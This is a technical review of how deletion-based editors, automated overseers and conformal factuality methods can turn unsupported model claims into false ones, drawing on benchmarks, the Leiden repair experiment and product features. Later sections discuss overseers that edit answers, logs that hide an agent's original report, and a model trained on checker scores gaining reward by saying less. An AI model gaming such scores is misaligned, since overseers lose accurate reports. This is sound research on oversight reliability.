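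The most recent evidence concerns words such as "probably" and "might". Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, tested 29 models with 14,320 short prompts. Some of the inferences resemble deletions. "It is probable that Savir and Ashwin will be at the party" entails the same statement about Savir alone, but a statement that something is probable does not entail that it is certain.

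The table shows results for five of the models on questions in a plain form, such as "Is it true that…?". The last column, calculated from these results, shows what share of the inferences a model accepts would be invalid if one in ten of the inferences it checked were invalid.

| Model (2026 test) | Valid inferences accepted | Invalid inferences rejected | Invalid share of accepted inferences |
|---|---|---|---|
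| Gemma 4 31B | 97.7% | 98.0% | 0.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 89.2% | 87.0% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 67.1% | 88.7% | 1.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.4% | 64.8% | 3.8% |
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 99.7% | 3.0% | 9.8% |

If b is the share of inferences that are invalid, r the share of invalid ones that the model rejects and a the share of valid ones that it accepts, the last column is:

b(1 − r) / (b(1 − r) + (1 − b)a)

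Qwen's smallest model accepts nearly every inference, so using it would reduce the share of invalid inferences only from 10% to 9.8%. GPT-5.4-mini rejects too many valid inferences. It accepted the one about Savir in the example above only 23% of the time, although dropping one of two people joined by "and" is among the safest deletions.

The paper's headline result, that only nine of the 29 models beat chance, makes the models look worse than the table does. Each model's score is the lower of its accuracy on questions whose answer is yes and its accuracy on questions whose answer is no, and half of the questions are negated, as in "Is it false that…?" On plain questions alone, which an automatic check can always use, ten models beat chance by the same measure.

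These results probably also understate what current models can do. Hasan and colleagues turned off step-by-step reasoning where they could and read only the first word of each answer, and stronger models have appeared since. Gemma 4 31B's near-perfect scores on plain questions show that even a direct answer can be reliable for simple sentences. But the test doesn't cover "no", "every" or restrictions such as "on the higher dose", so it gives only indirect evidence about the deletions that do the most harm.

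Conditionals have had less attention. Hasan and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Holliday, Mandelkern and Zhang, who tested 29 models on 20 inference patterns involving conditionals, "might" and "must". Every model made basic errors, and GPT-4, the strongest, gave logically inconsistent answers. For example, it accepted one form of argument with "must" but rejected the corresponding form with "might". These results describe models as of 2024, and models have improved a great deal since then.

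### Knowing the rule and applying it

A model can have the information it needs for an inference and not use it. McCoy and colleagues cite an earlier finding that BERT handled subject–verb agreement well, which requires identifying the subject of a sentence. Yet after training on MultiNLI, it labeled every inference from sentences like "The doctor saw the lawyer" to "The lawyer saw the doctor" as entailment.

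Something similar may be true of monotonicity. In *Language Models Use Monotonicity to Assess NPI Licensing*, Jumelet, Denić and colleagues (2021) trained small language models on Wikipedia articles and recorded their internal activity just before words such as "any" and "ever". A simple classifier could use these recordings to tell upward from downward positions with 97% accuracy. Accuracy was still 95% when the language models' training data contained no sentences with "any", "ever" or similar words, so the classifier was not merely detecting that such a word was likely to come next.

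When Jumelet and colleagues tested the classifier on a construction left out of its own training, accuracy was 97% for negative words such as "no", 81% for conditionals, 78% for quantifiers such as "every" and 66% for superlatives. They did not ask these models to judge entailment. Their result is evidence that learning to predict text can produce a representation of monotonicity, but not that a model will use it when approving an edit.

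The wording of a question can greatly affect a model's accuracy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 78.5% of questions correctly when they began "Is it incorrect that…?" or "Is it invalid to conclude that…?", but only 17.5% when they used "not correct" and "not valid" instead. For Claude Opus 4.7, the figures were 78.1% and 20.8%. Hasan and colleagues note that "Is it not correct that…?" can sound like an invitation to agree, so some of the drop comes from ambiguity rather than poor logic. The five forms of plain question they tried had average accuracies within four percentage points of each other.

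Subject matter also affected the results. If two things are each probable, it does not follow that both will happen. Sonnet 4.6 rejected this inference 96.5% of the time when it was about two people at one party, but only 56.5% of the time when it was about one person attending an event and giving a presentation. So a model that correctly answers a few sample questions about "probably" may still approve the same error in a different sentence.

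Another obstacle is that verifiers usually compare a claim with a source, while detecting a bad deletion requires comparing the original claim with what remains after the deletion. A model that does well on the first task may not do well on the second. *CLATTER* (Eliav, Cattan and colleagues, 2025) tested verifiers on claims that language models had written from given sources. MiniCheck's accuracy was between 56% and 66% on the three datasets, and eight general language models scored between 67% and 86% when asked directly. These figures cover all kinds of claims, so a verifier could reach them while failing on most claims that contain "no" or "if".

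Eliav and colleagues instructed reasoning models to split each claim, find evidence for every part and combine the verdicts, which raised the models' average accuracy by 3.8 percentage points. But the instructions assume that a claim is equivalent to its parts, which is often false for claims with "no" or "if".

The same study includes a measure close to a deletion check. Eliav and colleagues call a split "sound" to the extent that the original claim entails the sub-claims. They scored soundness by hand, along with the other steps of the models' reasoning, because they thought automatic scoring might be too noisy.

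### Test sentences and real edits

None of these test sets is made up of claims left after real edits. HANS fills templates with nouns such as "lawyer", "senator" and "artist". HELP's program drops phrases whether or not anyone would have reason to question them, and 146 of the 500 pairs that its creators checked by hand were unnatural. In MED, workers mostly added detail to sentences, and the deletions come from reversing the pairs.

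AL Jallad, Ghneim and Rebdawi (2025) survey diagnostic test sets and describe one from 2022, NaN-NLI, that comes closer. Its premises contain negations that apply to only part of a clause, and its conclusions come from small changes, including deleting a negation or a clause. But these changes are meant to bring out different interpretations of the premise, not to remove words that a source fails to support.

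Test sets also tend to avoid ambiguous sentences. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) excludes questions when it is unclear which words the negation applies to. That makes the scores easier to interpret, but a system that edits model answers can't exclude such sentences. If an answer contains "All the patients did not recover", which can mean that none did or that some didn't, the system must still decide whether a deletion is safe.

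Real edits would also show how often bad deletions occur, which matters as much as a model's accuracy. If Sonnet 4.6's results on plain questions carried over to deletions, and one deletion in a hundred were bad, 0.4% of the deletions it approved would be bad. If three in ten were bad, the figure would be 13%. The rate might be near the lower figure for a checker that mostly marks names and dates in simple affirmative sentences. It could be much nearer the higher one for a checker that works on medical or legal text, which has many exceptions and conditions.

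## Automatic editors and overseers that delete from model outputs

Some products correct a model's answer before anyone reads it. An editor is a system that deletes, replaces or rewrites parts of a model's output. An automated overseer, which supervises another model's outputs, acts as an editor when it changes an answer instead of approving, flagging or blocking it.

Most editors follow roughly the same steps:

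1. **Detect.** A model decides whether the answer contains anything that the source doesn't support.
2. **Locate.** The same model or another one finds the claims or words responsible.
3. **Act.** The editor deletes them, replaces them with material from the source, or rewrites the passage.
4. **Recheck.** A verifier compares the new text with the source. If the text fails, the editor tries again or deletes more.

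In the seizure trial, deleting "on the higher dose" from the claim with "no" leaves a sentence that the source contradicts. An editor can't replace the words with the correct dose, because the source doesn't mention one. A rewrite might produce "Two of the 200 patients had seizures", which the source supports but which was not in the model's output.

A recheck against the source should stop the deletion, but it will pass the rewrite. The result also depends on what counts as passing. For example, a recheck that looked only for contradictions would accept "No patient had a rash" if the source didn't mention rashes.

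### From blanks to repeated small edits

In August 2021, Thorne and Vlachos presented a method called mask-then-correct. A masker replaces suspect words in a claim with blanks, and a corrector fills the blanks using evidence from Wikipedia. Few datasets pair false claims with corrections, so they trained the corrector on supported claims, having it use the evidence to restore words that had been blanked out. Given a false claim, it should then fill the blanks with what the evidence supports.

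The simplest masker, which blanked every word of the claim that did not occur in the evidence, worked best. Human raters found that 57.9% of the resulting sentences had support and that 40.0% corrected the original error. A model trained directly on pairs of false and correct claims reached 64.7% and 48.9% with evidence found by the same search.

This masker can find a wrong name or date but not a missing restriction, because every word of a claim that lacks a restriction can still appear in the evidence. Thorne and Vlachos report that their corrector copies a claim unchanged if none of its words are masked.

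Blanking too many words can also leave the corrector with so little of the claim that it changes the topic. For example, a claim about the length of Maria Theresa's reign became one about her date of birth. A masker that relied on a fact-checking model blanked runs of about five or more words in 15% of claims, compared with 3% for the simple masker.

Another correction changed "Poldark aired on HBO" to "Poldark premiered on TV", because the evidence didn't name the channel. The word "premiered" adds the claim that this was the first showing. "Poldark aired on TV" would have followed from the original claim, since HBO is a television channel.

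In 2023, Chen, Xu and colleagues, in *Converge to the Truth*, described such changes of meaning as semantic drift and tried to prevent them by editing one word or name at a time. Their system, VENCE, runs for 20 rounds. In each round it proposes to insert, delete or replace something, then accepts or rejects the change with the help of a score called energy:

E(x) = E_LM(x) + E_V(x) + E_H(x)

The energy has three terms, and lower is better. The first is lower for fluent sentences. The second is −log P, where P is the verifier's probability that the evidence supports the sentence. The third counts the words that differ from the original claim. If fluency stays the same, raising P from 5% to 95% lowers the energy by about 2.9, which roughly offsets three changed words.

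In one example, VENCE starts with "One True Thing is a German film". It first deletes "German", leaving "One True Thing is a film", and in later rounds adds "American" and "drama". The deletion is safe because "German" is in an upward position. Deleting the same word from "One True Thing is not a German film" would leave the false claim that it is not a film. The third term would be the same for both deletions, so only the verifier could prevent the second.

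Three students judged 100 corrections from each system. VENCE corrected the original error in 74.7% of cases, compared with 55.3% for the earlier method with the simple masker. The share of supported sentences was only slightly higher for VENCE, at 84.0% compared with 81.3%. Small steps therefore seem to help mainly by keeping the correction on the same topic as the claim.

### Editing under a constraint

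The 2026 version of *LaSEr-Edit* also makes local edits, but it trains a small model for each constraint, such as not contradicting a given text. It edits the words that most affect this model's score. Another model proposes replacements of different lengths, including empty ones, which delete the words. The system can repeat these steps until the text meets the constraint.

The paper's case for local edits is that regenerating a whole answer can introduce new violations. Large changes are also harder for people to follow.

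However, its test for contradictions counts an edited sentence as consistent if NLI models label it entailed or neutral. An edit can therefore turn a contradicted claim into an unsupported one and still count as a success.

The paper also treats a missed error as worse than a wrongly marked word, because an editor that chooses replacements can put the original word back. An editor that only deletes can't restore it, so wrongly marking "on the higher dose" may do more harm than missing an error.

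Knowing exactly where an error is does not guarantee a good edit. In one test, a language model with 7 billion parameters had to make sets of contradictory answers about images consistent. It succeeded on 47.7% of the sets when given the correct error locations, and on 45.3% when given *LaSEr-Edit*'s predictions. When the small model also ranked the possible replacements, the success rate was 97.0%. Most of these edits changed a single word, and the rate was only 41.3% on a harder set of contradictory sentences.

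### A score for keeping the meaning

Santra, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Mask-to-Correct+*, make preserving meaning an explicit goal. They want a correction to keep a claim's core meaning, structure and intent and to change only the incorrect words. Their system masks different parts of a claim in turn and has a language model correct each version from retrieved evidence. It then chooses among these corrections and the original claim using a score:

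F = λ × entailment + (1 − λ) × overlap

The entailment part of the score is an NLI model's estimate of how well the evidence supports the new sentence. The overlap part is ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that the new sentence and the original claim share in the same order. Neither part measures whether the original claim entails the new sentence.

Overlap does not show whether a deletion is harmful. Deleting "on the higher dose" from the two seizure sentences gives an overlap of 0.71 for the one with "no", where the deletion is harmful, and 0.67 for the one with "some", where it is harmless.

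The original claim always has an overlap of 1. With λ = 0.5, an edited sentence is therefore chosen only if its entailment score rises by more than its overlap falls. In one of the paper's examples, the NLI model scored the false claim "The Giver is a TV show" at 0.975 and the correct "The Giver is a film" at 0.997. The correction gained 0.022 in entailment but lost 0.233 in overlap, so the system kept the false claim.

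The full system repeats the process with several search methods and takes a majority vote. For "There are currently 417 Mormon members as of 2017", one candidate gave the right figure, 15,882,417, but the vote produced "There are 64,123 members as of 2017". Santra and colleagues attribute the error to the voting. The new sentence also omits "Mormon", so a reader cannot tell which members the figure refers to.

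They also tested the deletion-only system that Fabbri and colleagues built for news summaries. It scored 26.1 on FEVER claims, compared with 50.7 for Mask-to-Correct+. These are SARI scores, which compare the words a system kept, added and deleted with those in a reference correction. The references often replace a wrong word with the right one, so a system that can't add words is unlikely to score well, and the result is weak evidence against deletion.

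### The Leiden repair experiment

Mulakkayala and colleagues at Leiden University tested deletion and two alternatives on the same answers. They used the test set of RAGTruth, in which human annotators had marked unsupported words. A Llama 2 model trained to detect unsupported content flagged 916 of the 2,700 answers. According to the annotations, 740 of these had unsupported content and 176 had none. The model missed another 203 answers with unsupported content, which stayed unchanged.

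A rule-based program split the 916 answers into 7,926 claims. The language model Qwen-2.5-32B then acted as the verifier and estimated the probability that the source supported each claim. The researchers sent the 3,014 claims with a probability below 0.5 to three repair methods:

- Deletion removes every one of these claims.
- Substitution replaces a claim with the most similar piece of the source, or deletes the claim if that piece fails a check.
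- Rewriting asks a smaller Qwen model for a new version. If that fails the check, the system tries substitution and then deletion.

The check rejects any text with a number, date or name that isn't in the source, then runs the verifier again. Only 913 of the 1,686 proposed rewrites passed.

Three judge models compared every complete answer with its source and marked unsupported spans. An answer with at least one marked span counted as hallucinatory. Some percentages in the table are calculated from the differences that Mulakkayala and colleagues report.

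| | Original | Deletion | Substitution | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims kept | 100% | 62.0% | 71.6% | 79.3% |
| Text kept | 100% | 64.3% | About 75% | 80.1% |
| Hallucinatory, according to Qwen-2.5-32B | 93.6% | 54.4% | 61.9% | 65.2% |
| Hallucinatory, according to Llama-3.1-70B | 91.4% | 65.3% | 69.1% | 70.5% |
| Hallucinatory, according to Gemma-2-27B | 99.2% | 95.0% | 96.4% | 97.7% |

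Deletion ranked first, substitution second and rewriting third under every judge, although the difference between substitution and rewriting under Llama could be due to chance. The size of the effect varied much more between judges. Deletion lowered the share of hallucinatory answers by 39 percentage points with Qwen as the judge, but by only 4 with Gemma.

The results also varied by task. As measured by Qwen, deletion lowered the share by about 48 points for summaries and answers to questions, but by 34 points for descriptions written from business records. The descriptions made up 63% of the responses, so they had the most influence on the overall figures.

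#### Why it deletes whole claims

The verifier gives each claim a single score and doesn't identify the unsupported words, so the deletion method can only remove whole claims. In the example of the arrested woman, it deletes the supported claim about a possible prison term along with the unsupported date, while rewriting keeps "She could face 15 years in prison".

Deleting whole claims avoids most of the errors that come from cutting words after "no" or "every", but this depends on how the program splits sentences. If it split "The fine doubles unless the driver pays within 14 days" before "unless", and the verifier rejected only the exception, deletion would leave a false claim. Mulakkayala and colleagues do not report whether such splits occurred.

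A model that rewrites a claim can delete part of it. In one case, a model shortened "The ambiance is classy and casual, with upscale and trendy elements" to "The ambiance is classy and casual", which follows from the original. The same model could shorten "No patient on the higher dose had a rash" to "No patient had a rash", which does not follow. The new sentence contains no number, date or name, so only the verifier could reject it.

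#### Edits to clean answers

The verifier flagged many more claims than the annotators had marked. Of the 6,921 claims that the researchers could match to positions in the annotated answers, the verifier flagged 2,584, but only 1,035 of those overlapped with a human mark. Its precision was therefore 0.401, and its recall was 0.858. A stricter threshold, repairing only claims with a probability below 0.1, would have raised precision only to 0.464 and lowered recall to 0.789.

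As a result, the system edited 83.5% of the 176 answers that the annotators considered clean. The deletion method removed an average of 2.69 claims from each clean answer it changed.

This percentage covers only the 176 clean answers that the detector had flagged by mistake. The detector correctly passed the other 1,581, so the system edited 147 of the 1,757 clean answers, or about 8%. An editor that skipped the first detection step and sent every answer to this verifier could change many more.

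Some of the edits may also have been justified. RAGTruth's annotators missed a fair number of errors, so the verifier may be more precise than it appears. Mulakkayala and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell from their data whether the edits removed real errors or damaged sound answers.

#### What the judges cannot show

The judges can't settle that question either. Before any repair, Qwen, Llama and Gemma labelled 74%, 78% and 98% of the clean answers as hallucinatory. Pairwise agreement was also low (Cohen's kappa between 0.07 and 0.48). Their shared ranking of the three methods is therefore more reliable than any single percentage.

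When Qwen served as both verifier and judge, it still found unsupported content in 54% of the answers after the deletion method had removed every claim it rejected as a verifier. Qwen may apply different standards to single claims and whole answers. Some deletions may also have created new problems, for example by removing a sentence that the next one depended on. The experiment does not show which of these explanations accounts for the result, or whether both do.

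The researchers did not measure how many new false claims the repairs created. Each judge compared the repaired answer with the source, not with the original answer, and the results record only whether the judge found at least one error. An answer with three false claims before the repair and one new one after it would count as hallucinatory both times. Counting new false claims would require comparing every changed sentence with both its original and the source.

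The researchers also did not measure whether the repaired answers were complete, helpful or fluent. In one case, substitution replaced a claim about a restaurant's ambience with a sentence about its menu, and this counted as retained content in the retention measures.

### Correction features in products

In September 2024, Microsoft announced a correction feature that rewrites or deletes unsupported sentences in model answers. It finds these sentences with a language model that Microsoft trained for natural language inference (NLI). Microsoft's documentation still listed the feature as a preview in May 2026.

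According to katelynrothney's post, customers had asked what they could do with unsupported text besides blocking it. The post lists detection, an optional explanation, correction and output, but no recheck of the corrected text. An application may add that check itself.

An example in Microsoft's documentation shows how a correction can leave out a restriction in the source. A customer asks for the current interest rate, and the model answers, "The interest rate is 5%." The source text is "As of July 2024, the interest rate is 4.5%." The corrected answer is "The interest rate is 4.5%", without the date. If the rate has changed since July 2024, this answer is false even though the source is accurate.

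The model's answer had no date, so the correction deleted nothing from it. But the correction left out a date that would have warned the customer that the figure might be old. The documentation advises developers to use the most recent sources in fields such as finance, which reduces the risk but does not tell the customer how recent the figure is.

The Decoder's *Microsoft unveils AI hallucination 'correction' tool* reports that Microsoft promises better agreement with the source documents but not perfect accuracy. It names Google's Vertex AI as a similar service that can check answers against Google Search. Neither Microsoft's announcement nor its documentation gives an error rate for the corrections.

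### Apple's notification summaries

Apple's iPhone notification summaries are the best-known example of a product introducing false statements when it shortens text. The feature writes new summaries instead of deleting words from the original, so its errors are only indirect evidence about deletion.

In December 2024, some readers received an AI-generated Apple news summary that appeared to come from the BBC and falsely stated that Luigi Mangione, who was accused of killing the chief executive of UnitedHealthcare, had shot himself. According to the BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts*, the feature displayed false headlines next to news organisations' logos. It also produced inaccurate summaries of headlines from Sky News, the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post*.

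One of these errors closely resembles a bad deletion. Willison (2024) reports that the feature shortened a *New York Times* headline about an International Criminal Court arrest warrant for Israeli prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu to "Netanyahu arrested". A warrant permits an arrest but does not mean one has happened, so leaving out the warrant has much the same effect as deleting "permitted to". But deletion alone could not have produced this summary, because the feature also changed "arrest" to "arrested".

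Apple suspended the summaries for news and entertainment apps on 16 January 2025, according to SAN's *Apple pulling new AI news summary feature after series of false headlines*. It brought them back that July in a test version of iOS 26, with a warning quoted in AppleInsider's *Apple brings back notification summaries for news in iOS 26*: "Summarization may change the meaning of the original headlines." Pearl (2026) reports in *Apple to Reportedly Take Another Stab at Mixing AI and News* that news summaries still carried a red warning in August 2026.

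These articles describe individual mistakes and don't report how many summaries were accurate, so they don't show how common the errors were. The feature also used a small model that ran on the phone, which Willison understood to have about 3 billion parameters. Larger models may make fewer such mistakes.

### False sentences with a checker's approval

An overseer that edits an answer may replace an unsupported claim with a false one and present the result as corrected. Readers have less reason to doubt "No patient had a seizure" if the answer is labeled as checked against its source. An overseer that only flags the answer leaves the original for someone else to examine.

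This risk is inferred from how editors work. None of the experiments above measured how often it happens or whether readers trust corrected text more. Apple's summaries are a partial parallel, because the logos beside the false headlines made them seem more credible.

A recheck would catch some of these sentences. In the Leiden experiment, the verifier missed 171 of the 1,206 claims that overlapped with a human mark, or 14%. If sentences created by bad deletions were about as easy to detect as those claims, a recheck would miss roughly one in seven. The share could be higher, because overgeneralisations were among the errors that both annotators and detectors most often overlooked.

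### Readers and logs that see only the edited text

Microsoft's feature corrects an answer before the user can see the original. The service returns the corrected text in a separate field, so developers can store both versions. If they store only the corrected text, nobody can later tell which statements came from the model and which from the editor. The design is documented, but its effect on later investigations is an inference.

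Losing the original output matters most when an overseer has to judge the model's honesty. Suppose an AI agent reports, "I did not delete any files outside the test folder." The activity log shows that it deleted two files but doesn't record where they were. An editor removes "outside the test folder" as unsupported, leaving "I did not delete any files." Anyone who compares this sentence with the log will conclude that the agent lied, although its original report may have been true.

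Edited records can also make a model look better than it is. If an editor removes most of a model's invented details, people who read only the edited answers will underestimate how often the model invents things. They may then give it work where no editor or source is available.

### Scores that reward saying less

The Leiden experiment provides direct evidence of this risk, since deletion scored best on unsupported content and kept the least text. A measure of unsupported content would give an empty answer a perfect score, and Mulakkayala and colleagues warn that a system can look arbitrarily good on it by deleting enough of the answer.

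Part of the improvement would occur even if an editor chose claims at random. If each claim has an independent chance q of being unsupported, the probability that an answer with n claims contains at least one unsupported claim is:

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

With q at 10%, this probability is 61% for nine claims and 41% for five. These counts are close to the Leiden experiment's averages of 8.7 claims before deletion and 5.4 after. The verifier clearly chose better than chance, but the experiment didn't include a comparison with random deletion, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from removing the right claims and how much from shorter answers.

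The same kind of score can also favour a bad deletion over leaving a claim alone. If "No patient on the higher dose had a rash" and "No patient had a rash" are both unsupported, each counts as one error, so the score can't show that deleting "on the higher dose" made the error worse by extending the claim to more patients.

### Edited answers as training data

Developers could also use edited answers to train later models. This risk is entirely inferred, because none of the studies above trained a model on an editor's output.

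If developers train the new model on the edited answers as verified examples, a bad deletion teaches it to draw a conclusion that the source doesn't support. For the seizure trial, the example would pair a report of two seizures with the answer "No patient had a seizure". If developers train the model on pairs of original and edited answers, it could also learn that removing a restriction is a normal way to correct a claim, and it would then make the same mistake when editing other answers.

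Developers could instead use a checker's score as a reward during training. A model could then raise its score by making fewer claims, without making the remaining claims more accurate. The size of this effect would depend on whether training also rewarded completeness.

Such learning is plausible, because BERT learned from its training data to accept almost any shortened sentence. The damage from edited answers would depend on how many contain bad deletions. The Leiden experiment, the closest test of a complete editor, did not count these.

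## Statistical guarantees obtained by removing statements

The Leiden system repaired every claim that its verifier considered more likely unsupported than supported. That cut-off does not show how often the repaired answers will be correct. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, by Christopher Mohri and Tatsunori Hashimoto, shows how to choose a cut-off so that, once the statements that fail it are removed, an answer has, for example, at least an 80% chance of being entirely correct. They call this conformal factuality, after conformal prediction, a statistical technique that uses cases with known outcomes to limit the error rate on new ones.

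### Choosing a threshold from labelled answers

A language model answers a question and splits its answer into sub-claims. The system then scores each sub-claim, deletes the low-scoring ones and merges the rest into a new text. In the version that worked best, GPT-4 writes five more answers to the same question, and a sub-claim scores higher when more of these answers support it.

The threshold for deletion comes from answers that people have already checked. For each of these, the system finds the lowest threshold that removes every false sub-claim. Suppose nine checked answers need these thresholds:

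0, 0.12, 0.20, 0.31, 0.38, 0.45, 0.57, 0.64, 0.83

The first answer had no false sub-claims, so it needs no deletions. In the last, a false sub-claim scored 0.83. (For simplicity, the system here keeps only sub-claims that score above the threshold.)

A new answer also has a threshold that would remove all its false sub-claims, but nobody knows what it is. If the new question comes from the same mix as the other nine, its threshold is equally likely to be the lowest of the ten, the second lowest, and so on. It therefore has an 80% chance of being no higher than the eighth value on the list, 0.64, so using 0.64 as the threshold has an 80% chance of removing all the false sub-claims. If the new answer's sub-claims score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, the system deletes the third.

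In general, with n checked answers and an acceptable error rate α, the threshold is the kth lowest value, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. For a 90% target, k is 9 and the threshold rises to 0.83. For 95%, k is 10, but there are only nine values, so the system would have to delete everything. A 95% target requires at least 19 checked answers.

The guarantee holds on average over questions, so a system could meet an 80% target overall and still do much worse on obscure people than on famous ones. It also depends on which answers people happened to check. In Mohri and Hashimoto's tests, the share of correct answers had a standard deviation of about nine percentage points across random samples. If the questions change, for example from biographies to legal advice, the guarantee no longer applies.

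### Results on GPT-4

Mohri and Hashimoto checked GPT-4's answers to 50 questions from each of three collections. They counted an answer as correct only if all its sub-claims were correct.

| Questions | Correct before deletion | Correct after deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for biographies (FActScore) | 30% | 80% |
| Google searches (NaturalQuestions) | 78% | 93% |
| Maths problems (MATH) | 75% | 95% |

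For biographies, reaching 80% required deleting about half of the sub-claims. A gain of about 15 points required deleting a quarter of the sub-claims for searches and a tenth for maths. These results are for GPT-4 around the start of 2024, and a newer model would probably need fewer deletions.

The way statements were labeled also affects the figures. Subjective statements counted as correct and unverifiable ones as incorrect, so some of the deleted sub-claims may have been true. An answer also counted as correct if all its sub-claims were deleted. For a biography of a Colombian high jumper, the system deleted everything and recommended a search engine instead.

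### What the proof requires of a deletion

The proof describes correctness in terms of entailment. Let y* be a reference text that contains the truth, and let y be an answer. The entailment set of y contains every statement that entails it:

E(y) = {y′ : y′ ⇒ y}

The answer is correct if y* is in its entailment set, the set of statements that entail it. "Lincoln was born in Kentucky" has a larger entailment set than "Lincoln was born in Hodgenville, Kentucky" because it is vaguer. An empty answer asserts nothing, so every statement entails it.

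Let F_t(x) be the text that remains of the answer to question x at threshold t. Each checked answer then has the score

r(x, y*) = inf {t : y* ∈ E(F_j(x)) for every j ≥ t}

This is the lowest threshold from which the remaining text is correct and stays correct at every higher threshold. ("Inf" is the lower limit of a set of numbers.) The method takes the kth lowest of these scores as its threshold, q, and guarantees that

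P(the remaining text is correct) ≥ 1 − α

This lower bound requires only that the checked and new questions come from the same mix, and that the highest threshold leaves an empty answer, so that every answer has a score. It holds even if deletions do not make an answer weaker. If a new answer's score is no higher than q, the text that remains at q is correct by definition.

Even a bad deletion does not break the lower bound. Suppose both seizure patients took the lower dose, and a system shortens a true claim in two stages:

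| Threshold | Remaining text | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No patient on the higher dose had a seizure. | Yes |
| 1 | No patient had a seizure. | No |
| 2 | Nothing | Yes |

The claim was correct to begin with, but its score is 2 because the text becomes false at threshold 1. Bad deletions among the checked answers therefore raise the threshold, so the system deletes more and users lose true statements. The guarantee still holds, provided that someone judges the text that remains at each threshold.

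The proof also gives an upper bound of 1 − α + 1/(n + 1) on the chance that the text is correct. With nine checked answers and an 80% target, the true rate would lie between 80% and 90%. The upper bound requires the text before each deletion to entail the text after it, which is the subject of the second of the two questions to ask about a remainder. The seizure example breaks this condition because its text is correct at threshold 0 despite a score of 2. A system that makes such deletions could therefore exceed its target by more than 1/(n + 1).

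### Judging sub-claims instead of the remaining text

Someone who checks an answer with 20 sub-claims might have to judge 20 shortened versions of it. To avoid this, Mohri and Hashimoto judge each sub-claim once and assume that a merged text is correct exactly when all its sub-claims are. This treats an answer as a list of statements joined by "and". Deleting a statement from such a list always weakens it, so both bounds follow. But the guarantee covers only the list, and it extends to the text people read only if the assumption holds.

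One of the paper's own examples shows how removing statements can fail. GPT-4 wrote that the Indian high jumper Sharad Kumar had polio as a child and that "despite this" he took up sport. The system deleted the mention of polio but kept the contrast, so the new biography says that Kumar pursued his passion "despite his condition" without naming any condition.

The other example is a maths problem that asks for the sum of all integers that satisfy |x| + 1 > 7 and |x + 1| ≤ 7. The integers are −8 and −7, so the answer is −15, but GPT-4 gave the integers as −7 and 7. The system deleted that statement but kept the next one, "The sum of the integers −7 and 7 is 0." The arithmetic is correct, so every remaining sub-claim is correct and the response passes. But because the sentence ends the solution, most readers will take 0 to be the answer.

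Deletion worked better on a problem about powers of the imaginary number i. GPT-4 evaluated one of three powers incorrectly, and the system removed only that step, leaving a correct partial solution.

A qualification in its own sentence poses a similar risk. Suppose an answer reads "No patient had a seizure. This applies only to the higher dose." If an annotator judges the first sentence alone, they will label it false, and the threshold will rise to remove it. If they read both sentences and label the first as true, the system could delete the second, leave a false statement and still count the answer as correct. Mohri and Hashimoto suggest showing the sub-claims next to the merged text so that users can check the merging. Users could then see anything the merging added, but not a qualification absent from both the sub-claims and the merged text.

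### Keeping the steps that other steps need

Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality*, address this problem for step-by-step reasoning. In their main example, the points (2, −5), (p, −14), (p + 2, −17) and (13, q) lie on a straight line, and the task is to find p + q. GPT-4's solution has eight steps:

1. The slope is −3/2.
2. The slope is also −9/(p − 2).
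3. Setting these equal gives −3/2 = −9/(p − 2).
4. Solving the equation gives p = 8.
5. The slope is also (q + 5)/11.
6. Setting this equal to −3/2 gives −3/2 = (q + 5)/11.
7. Solving this gives q = −16.5.
8. Therefore, p + q = −8.5.

Step 7 is wrong because q is −21.5, and step 8 is wrong too. The original method removes both, but also removes step 2. Step 3 still begins "Setting these equal", although only one slope now comes before it. Each remaining step is true, so the answer passes, but a reader can no longer see where −9/(p − 2) came from.

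Rubin-Toles and colleagues therefore require each remaining step to be deducible from the question, the earlier steps and accepted background knowledge, a property they call coherent factuality. They leave "deducible" undefined because a step obvious to a mathematician may not be obvious to a schoolchild.

To apply this standard, GPT-4o draws a graph with an arrow from one step to another if the second relies on the first. In the example, arrows run from steps 1 and 2 to step 3. A step's ancestors are all the steps it relies on, directly or indirectly. At each threshold, the system deletes the steps it rates as too risky, then deletes any step that has lost an ancestor. It chooses the threshold much as before, but judges each set of remaining steps as a whole. In the example, it keeps step 2 and deletes a different true step that no other step relies on.

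The proof again establishes a lower bound and an upper bound. The lower bound holds however bad the graph is, as long as people judge the sets of steps directly, but the upper bound requires a valid graph. One condition for validity is that adding steps cannot repair a faulty set that already includes the ancestors of all its steps.

That condition suits mathematics better than ordinary prose, where a later sentence can correct the impression an earlier one gives. Under the definition, the answer "No patient had a seizure. This applies only to the higher dose" counts as wrong because nothing before the first sentence supports it, even though someone who reads both sentences is not misled. The qualification would have to come first for the answer to pass.

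On the maths problems, the method reached 90% coherent factuality while keeping close to 80% of the steps. The original method missed its targets by this stricter standard. Coherent answers were also easier to check. When GPT-4o looked for errors in the shortened solutions, it wrongly reported errors in 17% of the coherent ones and 32% of the others. When a model completed solutions shortened for a 95% target, 10% of the results had errors if it started from coherent solutions, 26% if it started from the others, and 28% if it started from nothing.

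The researchers checked ten graphs from each model by hand and found that all ten from GPT-4o were valid, but only four from Llama 3.1 70B were. The graphs for biographies were nonsensical and contained cycles, in which statements relied on each other. Rubin-Toles and colleagues attribute this to biographies having no inherent order of reasoning. The method is therefore unlikely to help with a text like the one about Kumar, where one sentence depends on another for its meaning rather than its proof.

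### Later methods that use dependencies

Coherent factuality may still remove up to 60% of the true steps at targets above 90%, according to Hittesdorf, Salzetta and Cheng (2026) in *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality*. They train the scoring rule to keep as many true steps as possible, which increased the number kept by up to 141% on maths problems. The trained scores go into the original procedure, so the method keeps its guarantee and still relies on the graph.

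*Inference-Time Conformal Reasoning with Valid Factuality Control for Large Language Models* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that stops a model before it makes an error instead of deleting steps afterwards. After each new step, the system scores the whole solution so far. The score includes a length penalty large enough that the score never falls as the solution grows. When the score passes a threshold, generation ends and the system returns the steps up to that point.

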